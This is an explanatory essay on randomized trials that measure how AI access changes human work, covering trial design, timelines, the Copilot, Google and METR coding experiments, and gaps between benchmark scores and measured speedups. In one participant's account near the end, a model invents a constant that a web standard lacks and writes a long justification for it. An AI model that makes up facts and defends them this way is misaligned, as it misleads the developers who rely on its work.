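# Randomized trials with human participants as slow evidence in AI research

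## What human trials measure and why they take months

In a randomized controlled trial, or trial for short, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to different conditions and compare the outcomes. In AI research, one group usually gets access to an AI system and a comparison group works without it. Researchers use these trials to find out, for example, whether programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant, or whether novices with a chatbot get further in a laboratory than novices with only a search engine.

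Most measurement of AI involves no users. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score a model, automatically or against an answer key. They can run it in hours and repeat it when a new model comes out. The score describes the model, whereas a trial measures what changes for people who have the model. The trial's result is a treatment effect, the average difference in outcome caused by assignment to the AI condition, which can be positive, zero or negative.

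Reproducing published results is a task that has been studied with both a benchmark and a human trial. The benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) a paper's code and data and has it reproduce the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that one agent scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and several others scored 97.4%. They also ran a small randomized experiment in which people tried to reproduce 20 machine learning and social science papers, with or without an agent, and had up to three hours per attempt. People were about twice as fast with an agent. The true speedup is probably larger, since a fifth of the unaided sessions reached the time limit before the work was finished.

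The factor of two cannot be derived from the 100% score. An agent that solves every task might save a person nearly all of the time, or very little if checking its answers takes as long as doing the work. The score also depends on the agent software as well as the model. GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting scored 94.9% in one piece of agent software and 51.3% in another.

### A small invented trial

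Suppose a company with 40 data analysts wants to know whether an AI assistant reduces the time they take to write a routine script for cleaning a customer file. If the analysts could choose, the faster and more motivated ones might take the assistant, and the speed they already had would look like an effect of the AI. To avoid this selection effect, the company uses randomization, drawing lots to decide which 20 analysts get the assistant and which 20 do not. The two groups may still differ at the start, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large chance differences tend to be.

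The 20 analysts without the assistant are allowed to use a search engine and the software manual. Any result is relative to this control condition. If the company had also given these analysts an experienced colleague to ask, the assistant would probably have looked less useful.

Analysts with the assistant take 80 minutes on average and the others take 100, so the estimated treatment effect is a saving of 20 minutes. But individual times vary, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes in each group, and a different random assignment would have given a different estimate. The standard error of the difference is $30 \times \sqrt{1/20 + 1/20} \approx 9.5$ minutes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data at that level, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1 minute saved to 39. The company has learned that the assistant probably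 saves time, but it still knows little about the size of the saving.

Now suppose that five of the control analysts quietly use a chatbot on their phones and each saves the same 20 minutes. The control average drops from 100 minutes to 95, and the measured effect shrinks to 15 minutes. If the scatter stays the same, the interval now runs from 4 minutes lost to 34 minutes saved, so the trial no longer rules out that the assistant does nothing, even though it is as useful as before. This use of AI by members of the control group is called contamination.

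A few analysts in the AI group may never open the assistant. Their times should still count in that group, because the company randomized who was offered the assistant, not who used it. Dropping them would make the comparison depend again on the analysts' own choices.

The company may also have recorded errors, lines of code and the analysts' satisfaction. With enough outcomes, one will favour the AI by luck. Researchers usually guard against this with pre-registration. Before collecting any data, they file a dated plan in a public registry, specifying the main outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Readers can then check whether the researchers chose minutes as the main outcome in advance or afterwards.

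A trial can do all of this properly and still mislead. To describe how, methodologists distinguish several kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well the treatment and measurements match what the researchers mean to study. For example, completion time is a poor measure of productivity if the AI-assisted scripts break a week later. Internal validity is the extent to which assignment to the AI alone explains the difference between the groups. External validity is how well the effect carries over to other people, tasks and settings, such as analysts at another firm or the next version of the assistant.

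A workshop paper, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), adds two principles, one on whether the statistics support the claim and one on whether outsiders can check and repeat the work. It derives 33 guidelines from the five principles and offers a template for a claim that stays within its evidence. For the invented trial, the claim would be roughly that, among 40 analysts at one company, being assigned the assistant rather than a search engine and a manual saved an estimated 20 minutes (95% interval 1 to 39) on one script in a single session. Such results tend to be repeated as "AI makes analysts 20% faster", a broader claim that needs more evidence.

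The same work argues against the common term "uplift", as in "human uplift studies", which means the improvement in human performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated control condition. The word presupposes an improvement, and some trials find none. Organizations also disagree about its scope. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, has used it for help that AI gives to people who want to cause harm, while RAND, a research institute, has used it for any gain in performance. The term "treatment effect" avoids both problems.

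### Where the months go

Only a few sources give durations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees and says that such studies can take months to plan and run. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with people experienced in such trials, concludes that rigorous studies of long tasks may need months or years from design to completion. Neither paper breaks this time down by stage.

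Designing a trial is mostly labour. Researchers choose the population, the task, the control condition and the main outcome, then try the whole procedure on a few people. The Los Alamos team began with a version of ChatGPT that could handle voice and video, but switched to another model after volunteers found it distracting and fell back on text. AI could take over part of this work. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues suggested running AI agents through a draft protocol to find badly designed tasks cheaply, as a complement to human participants. But some of the piloting needs humans. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was too easy for the control group, and they suspect that finding one both hard enough and realistic would require testing candidate tasks on a great many volunteers.

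Most of the time spent on ethics review is waiting. A committee checks the risks to participants and the consent procedure, and researchers can write their application faster but can't make the committee meet sooner. Enrollment also has to wait for approval, as it did in the Los Alamos study. US rules may not require review for research without federal funding, so a private company might be able to skip it, but the Los Alamos team advises against that because review helps establish that the research is legitimate.

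Pre-registration takes only as long as writing the plan, which software could speed up. Researchers still have to file the plan before they see the data, because a plan filed afterward can't prevent them from choosing an analysis to fit the results.

Recruitment takes time because people have to hear about the study, qualify, consent and find a free slot. Researchers also need to measure participants' skill and experience with AI before randomization, because later measurements may already reflect the treatment. Money speeds up this stage more than software does. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

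Extra staff cannot shorten fieldwork below the time one participant needs. In the CORE-Bench experiment this was at most three hours per attempt. The Los Alamos task took about three days, including overnight waits, and each participant could try twice. A large online study of a short task may finish quickly because many participants can work at once, but a laboratory with only a few benches and a safety observer for every volunteer has to take them in turns. Some trials must also wait for the outcome they measure. For example, a trial that tests whether people still have a skill two months after losing access to the AI takes at least two months.

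Analysis is also labour, and is probably the easiest stage to speed up. Grading is often the slow part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using graders who don't know which group produced a piece of work, and checking that they agree with each other. Publication involves writing and waiting for reviewers, and sometimes for a security or legal department. Researchers can post a preprint without waiting for reviewers, but the gap between collecting data and releasing results can still be long. Paskov and colleagues' only fieldwork was interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, and RAND released the first version, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, as a working paper in March 2026.

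Good practice makes most of these stages longer. The 33 guidelines include piloting, compliance monitoring, independent verification and a stricter threshold for statistical evidence, which requires larger samples. The paper concedes that some teams will find this demanding, and that AI systems change faster than experiments usually run. It argues against adopting only the convenient parts, because being strong on one kind of validity doesn't make up for being weak on another. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

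### Sixteen studies as their researchers describe them

Paskov and colleagues wrote to 53 people who had run or were running studies of how access to language models changes human performance, and 16 agreed to talk. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomized trials with at least an AI group and a control group. Six dealt with biology or biological risk. The rest included software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and social science.

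Samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. With 110 analysts, the invented trial would have narrowed the interval to between 9 and 31 minutes saved, which is useful but not precise. Nine of the studies had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons.

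The interviews did not cover the whole field. Many interviewees were suggested by earlier ones, most worked in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. Companies run their own trials and publish some of them only as a few lines in a model's documentation, so the true share of unpublished work may well be higher than three in sixteen. One interviewee complained that it is often impossible to tell from such documents whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

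The practitioners disagreed about what to compare AI with. Some studies limited the control group to plain internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software, so the measured effects can't be compared even when the tasks are similar. The choice gets harder as AI features spread through ordinary tools, because a control group with no AI gives a clean comparison but may no longer resemble any real workplace.

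Contamination worried them more than it would worry a medical researcher, because patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug and anyone with a phone can get hold of a chatbot. They proposed locked-down laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study, during which participants may admit to having used AI and lose nothing by it. The researchers can then exclude their data. I'd expect this to help, but exclusion has a cost

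 of its own, since the people who cheat may be the ones who were stuck, and removing them makes the control group look better than it was.

Seven of the studies tried to assess the worst that an attacker could do with AI. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. They also have to pick one of many routes to harm to study. If AI gives no help along that route, it may still help along others, so the result is not grounds for general reassurance.

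### Why the next model needs a new trial

Researchers can update a benchmark by swapping in the new model and keeping everything else, but they can't update a trial this way. One of the practitioners described reviewers who ask why a study did not include some other model, and answered, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The participants have already done the task and learned from it, so a second round needs new people, which means repeating recruitment, consent and fieldwork.

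A tempting shortcut is to recruit only a new AI group and compare it with the old control group, which would save about half of the participants. But lots drawn today can't balance today's recruits against last year's. Any difference would mix the effect of the new model with everything else that had changed in the meantime, including the participants themselves. Another practitioner in Paskov and colleagues made this point about an interval of only six months, in which people become more familiar with language models and perform differently as a result. (The model can also change while a trial is still running, sometimes without notice.)

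When Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it reported that its Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial with human participants. It found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take long enough that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

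How much a trial's result should count therefore depends on how small an effect the trial could have detected with the participants it had, and on how long the result stays informative as models change. It also matters how often trials have contradicted what people expected from benchmark scores, and which decisions about safety or about building better systems have been based on trials. If AI systems come to do most AI research, another question is whether they could skip human trials, shorten them, or replace the participants with language models that answer as a person would.

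## Coding experiments in the laboratory and at work

Researchers have used two designs to measure how AI affects programmers' work. In the first, every participant gets the same programming task and a random half may use AI. In the second, called a field experiment, a company gives a randomly chosen group of its developers access to a tool during their ordinary work and counts what they complete over weeks or months. The best-known trials of both kinds took place between 2022 and 2024. Most of them tested tools that complete code as the developer types or rewrite a passage on request. They largely predate coding agents, which can edit a whole project on their own.

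### One task, with and without AI

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the most cited of these experiments in May and June 2022 (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers through the online marketplace Upwork and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Forty-five used GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model and suggested lines and functions as they typed. The other 50 worked without it but could search the internet. Each programmer was timed until the code passed twelve automatic tests. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval 21 to 89%).

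These averages leave out 10 people in the Copilot group and 15 in the control group who did not finish. Although participants were assigned to the groups at random, those who finished may differ in skill between the groups. This could make the estimated time saving too large or too small. It would be too small if Copilot kept some weaker programmers from giving up. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind the product.

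Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from that task and designed one closer to daily work at a large company. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers had to add a logging service to existing code, ten files with 474 lines, using Google's own infrastructure. The AI group had three internal features: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. On a logarithmic scale, where a few very slow sessions count for less, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

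The result weakened once the researchers adjusted for chance differences between the groups. In the AI group, 44% said they coded five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and such people were faster anyway. After adjustment for coding hours, seniority and prior use of AI, the coefficient for AI on the logarithm of time was −0.24, which gives the headline saving of $1 - e^{-0.24} \approx 21\%$. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more (p = 0.086), so it narrowly includes zero effect.

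A developer who finishes sooner may leave code that is harder for the next developer to work on. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI. The main outcome was how long the new participants took. The researchers also scored the code automatically on a scale from 1 to 10 that penalizes patterns known to make code hard to follow.

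They found no significant difference on either measure. Their Bayesian analysis suggests that any advantage of AI-assisted code was small and highly uncertain, and they saw no consistent sign of harm. But adding one feature is a short test that could easily miss problems that build up over years, such as code that grows longer than it needs to be. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI, which the researchers report as an observational result.

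### Access for part of the staff

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three field experiments with the 2022–2023 version of Copilot, which was still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the experiments to decide how widely to adopt it. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review) a developer completed per week. Across all 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised this number by an estimated 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

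| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | July – Dec 2023 | Sept – Oct 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Who got access first | Random individuals and teams | Random individuals | Teams in random order |
| Effect of use on pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error (points) | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| 95% interval | 2 to 53% | −19 to 55% | −30 to 138% |
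| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The intervals and weights in the table follow from the standard errors. Only Microsoft's estimate is distinguishable from zero on its own. The manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the developers but only about 6% of the weight, because every team there had access within weeks and the comparison was short. Output varies a great deal from week to week. Developers completed no pull requests in 63% of their weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture.

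Other outcomes differed between firms too. At Microsoft, reviewers approved pull requests about 10% more often. At Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often, but the share of successful attempts fell by 17%, possibly because they accepted suggestions and checked afterward whether they worked. Cui and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the differences, including Accenture's client work in many programming languages, but three firms are too few to test them.

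Their appendix also covers an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Data on who used the tool was also incomplete. Including this trial would lower the combined estimate to 21%. None of the trials was pre-registered, so readers have to rely on the researchers to disclose choices such as excluding this one.

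### Being offered a tool and using it

The companies could randomize who was offered Copilot but not who used it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers in the treatment group signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. By April, developers in the control group were asking for access, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. At Accenture, which offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams, take-up levelled off at a little over 60%.

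The earlier example of 40 data analysts shows what low take-up does to an estimate. Twenty of them get an assistant that cuts a task from 100 minutes to 80 for anyone who uses it. Suppose only five open it. The group's average is then

$$\frac{5 \times 80 + 15 \times 100}{20} = 95 \text{ minutes},$$

and the trial measures a saving of 5 minutes. This is the effect of assignment, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of use, they divide it by the difference in take-up between the groups, here 25 percentage points, and recover $5 / 0.25 = 20$ minutes.

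The division is valid only if the offer affects people's times solely by getting some of them to use the tool. Dividing by 0.25 also increases the standard error in the example from 9.5 minutes to 38. The estimate for users is still 20 minutes saved, but its interval runs from 54 minutes lost to 94 saved.

Cui and colleagues report that over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, assignment to the treatment group raised pull requests by 3.9% and using the tool raised them by 22%. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the offer increased use by only about 18 percentage points on average. For Microsoft and Accenture combined, the effect of assignment was 4.7% and the effect of use was 20%, and neither was statistically significant. The published estimate of 26% adds the manufacturer, includes later months and gives more weight to periods when take-up differed most between the groups.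 These choices are a sensible way to make the estimate more precise, but its statistical significance depends partly on them.

The effect of assignment estimates what a manager can expect after buying licences, provided that take-up is similar. It probably won't be, since about three-quarters of Microsoft's treatment group had tried Copilot by January 2024. The effect of use instead measures what Copilot did for people whom the offer persuaded to use it. At Microsoft, they may have been the developers who expected to gain most, whereas some at Accenture may have signed up to please their managers.

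### Why the estimates differ

The main results are reported in different units. A 55.8% reduction in time means working $1/(1 - 0.558) \approx 2.3$ times as fast. If working hours stay the same, a 26% increase in completed tasks means $1 - 1/1.26 \approx 21\%$ less time per task, which equals the Google estimate. With the same conversion, the interval from the company trials is a saving of 6 to 32%. A true saving of 25% would lie inside the intervals of all three studies, so chance could account for much of the gap between 56% and 21%.

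The first estimate looks high in hindsight. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that every later extension to a broader population produced a lower estimate. Chance could explain this, but the studies also differ in ways that would be expected to affect their results.

One difference is the task. A small web server written from scratch is self-contained, and code like it is common on the internet, whereas Google's engineers first had to find their way through unfamiliar code and internal systems. In a trial at ANZ Bank that Borg and colleagues describe, about 100 participants solved short algorithmic problems in Python, and Copilot users were 42.3% faster. This is consistent with the idea that AI helps more on short, self-contained tasks, but it is a single study with a different population.

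The measured effect also depends on the outcome measure. Participants in a timed session do little except code, while a working week also includes meetings, planning and reviews. Suppose coding takes half of a developer's week and AI halves the time it needs. The same work then takes three-quarters of a week, so weekly output rises by a third, even though the developer codes twice as fast.

Experience is the factor the researchers discuss most. Peng and colleagues found larger savings among less experienced programmers, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that junior and recently hired developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. At Google, senior engineers seemed to benefit more, but that difference could easily be chance. Paradis and colleagues think the difference in populations is the more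 likely reason their estimate is so far below Peng's, since many of Peng's freelancers earned little and probably varied more in skill. No trial has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

### More code, few more releases

Pull requests are an intermediate product, and most users benefit from software only once someone releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. The study was observational and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. When all three kinds of tool were in use (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone), commits, which are saved bundles of code changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers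 worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. With autocomplete alone, the kind of tool in the company trials, lines of code rose by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

The researchers explain this by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code, which extra code can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions. A simple production function with that elasticity is

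$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is the output of one stage. If both inputs start at 1 and only the code increases, output can never exceed $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$, however much code the AI writes. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a very large increase in code could end in a modest increase in releases.

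Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but their estimates may still be too high. The 36% increase in commits they found for autocomplete is slightly above the interval from the company trials, which runs from a 6% decrease to a 33% increase, although those trials covered different developers. The drop in the effect from commits to releases is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because a busy period should raise both.

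The number of finished products is also a poor measure of how much people use them. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), another study without randomization, used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in code by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI use raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. The benefits seemed to go to senior developers, whereas the company trials found larger gains among junior ones. AI could also change which kinds of work developers do, which a count of pull requests would not show. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, are studying this question in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work? Maybe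 Not*.

Researchers have not settled on what to measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, though a typical paper used about five. Some papers measured the time to complete a task with a clock, while others had developers rate it. Wittig and colleagues concluded that a statistical meta-analysis was not feasible and counted the direction of the results instead. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. They treat this comparison as exploratory because several results often came from the same paper.

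Self-reports don't always overstate a tool's benefit. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, participants guessed on average that Copilot gave them a 35% gain, well below the measured gain. But some questionnaires make it hard to report harm. A developer who disagrees that AI improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

Researchers often discuss why effects vary, but not systematically. Of the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, 15 linked their results to factors such as experience or the complexity of the task. Wittig and colleagues counted 44 factors, yet the median paper discussed only one. One paper, a trial by the research organization METR, discussed 21 of them. In that trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects.

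## METR's trials on developers' own projects

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) partly to find out whether AI might soon speed up AI research itself. Earlier experiments could not settle this because their set tasks were unlike most programming, and because a count of pull requests can rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR therefore timed developers on real tasks that they had written down in advance.

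### One coin toss per task

Sixteen experienced developers took part between February and June 2025. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed issues to work on, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to split any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on that issue.

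On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did the work, sent it for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the time they had spent. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

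Because every developer works under both conditions, an unusually fast programmer lowers both averages. Splitting 16 people into two groups of eight would have left far more to chance. The issues still varied a lot in difficulty, and the researchers adjusted for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time issue $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F_i$ is how long the developer predicted, before the coin toss, the issue would take without AI. The coefficient $\delta$ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else.

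By chance, the AI-allowed issues had a higher average forecast of time needed without AI, at 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. Average completion times were 34% higher with AI, but the regression, which adjusts for the forecasts, gives an increase of 19%.

As in the Google trial, the coefficient converts to a percentage change of $e^{\beta} - 1$, because a difference in logarithms is a ratio of times. The published result corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.079, so

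$$e^{0.174} - 1 \approx 19\%, \qquad e^{0.174 \pm 1.96 \times 0.079} - 1 \approx +2\% \text{ to } +39\%.$$

The conversion assumes that AI doesn't change how much completion times vary. If AI made a few issues take much longer, the average time would have risen by more than this formula shows.

### Felt and measured speed

Before the work began, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

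The developers were fairly good at estimating in general. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and they had some idea of where AI would help. On issues where they had predicted time savings of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, which is perhaps harder to estimate because it means comparing a session with one that never took place.

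The developers could stop using AI whenever it got in the way, so the average slowdown needs explaining. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is part of the reason, because people who believe a tool is saving them time have little reason to stop using it. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, but the developers disagreed about whether AI made the work easier.

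In 84 hours of usable screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they worked with AI. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up that output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

### Why benchmark scores suggested the opposite

METR (2026) later pointed out that when the trial ran, the best models could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That benchmark consists of real issues from open-source projects, so the slowdown surprised METR's researchers too.

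Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism and familiarity. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large and old, and contributors relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd line of code protects compatibility with an earlier version. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. The researchers call this evidence speculative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups properly.

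Grading also differs, because SWE-bench Verified accepts any code that passes its tests, whereas these projects have human reviewers with high standards. To see how much this matters, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model whose patches they accept 34% of the time therefore scores $34/68 = 50\%$. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style, while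 others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. In an earlier check, METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on only 18 tasks.

The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. METR claims only that the benchmark score overstates how much of the agents' first-draft work a project could use, not that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

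An invented example shows how a model can solve many issues and still cost time. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes by hand, and trying AI first costs $c$ minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. With probability $p$ the result is good enough, and otherwise the developer starts over. The expected time is

$$c + (1 - p) \times 100 \text{ minutes},$$

which is below 100 only if $c < 100p$. If $p$ is 0.5, roughly the benchmark score at the time, AI pays off whenever an attempt costs less than 50 minutes. If reviewers would reject half of those solutions, $p$ falls to 0.25 and the limit to 25 minutes. Real developers often repair a poor attempt instead of discarding it, so the numbers are only illustrative. METR itself says that the review results make the slowdown just "slightly less surprising".

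### Little practice, few developers, unusual projects

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience could explain the slowdown. But Becker and colleagues report that AI slowed down those with prior Cursor experience about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed issues hardly changed the result. They also saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. However, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. Including him brings the estimated speedup for this group to about zero. A few dozen hours of practice apparently made little difference, but two people are too few to show what much longer practice would do.

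Sixteen developers is a small sample, even with 246 issues. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result didn't come from one or two extreme cases. The researchers recalculated the confidence interval in several ways. Allowing for similarity among each developer's issues made little difference, but resampling developers as well as issues gave a somewhat wider interval. The published interval starts at +2%, so a wider one might include zero. Recruitment may also have skewed the sample, because people who depend on AI may have declined to give it up for half of their work. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one developer said afterward that having to work without AI would probably keep them from taking part again.

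METR largely agrees with its critics about the projects. AI could well bring large gains on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and few programmers have spent five years on one mature codebase. The trial therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier experiments that found AI saved time on set tasks.

There was little evidence for several other suspected problems with the result. Developers broke the no-AI rule in only 3 of the 54 recordings that the researchers checked, at least once by accident. On the same issues, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by self-reported time. Among developers who completed everything assigned to them, the slowdown was 21%.

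One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, reported that the AI repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring files. When asked to implement a web standard, one model invented a constant that the standard doesn't contain and produced a long justification for it. The maintainer found writing dozens of similar tests more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but didn't think it was faster. The maintainer doubted that inexperience with Cursor explained much, since the tool was easy to learn, and expected larger gains from running many agents in parallel.

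### The second trial and its missing data

METR started another trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. According to METR (2026), 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again randomized tasks the developers had specified beforehand, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

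With AI allowed, the returning developers' time changed by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers' time by −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The returning developers' estimate differs from the first trial's +19% by $\ln 0.82 - \ln 1.19 \approx -0.37$ on the log scale, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. A shift that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the first trial's estimate includes six developers who didn't return.

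METR nevertheless considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. They probably expect the most from AI, and if their expectations are even roughly right, the trial understates the average time saved.

Those who did take part could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The true average saving is $(7 \times 5 + 3 \times 60)/10 = 21.5\%$. If the developer submits only the seven, even a perfectly randomized trial would measure 5%.

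The pay cut probably made both problems worse, since $50 an hour is less compensation than $150 for working without a favourite tool. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the randomization. If developers abandoned the tasks that were taking longest, the finished tasks make work without AI look faster than it was, and AI look less useful than it was.

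Developers' time is hard to measure when they run agents in parallel. A developer who starts an agent and turns to something else may not know how many minutes to report for the first task. Counting the whole wait makes AI look too slow, while counting only the time spent attending to the task could miss the time lost in switching. The bias could go either way, though a trial that times tasks one after another captures little of the benefit of doing several at once. Developers also reported that quality, tests and documentation sometimes differed between the conditions, which could hide or exaggerate a gain from AI.

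METR thinks the estimates are likely a lower bound on the benefit. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that this minority may include the heaviest AI users.

An outside analyst, TFD (2026), estimated the effect of the missing tasks and developers in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Pooling both groups, TFD found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large effect, and no method can recover the results of tasks that nobody submitted. Even so, the estimate is well below the doubled speed or more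 that some developers claim.

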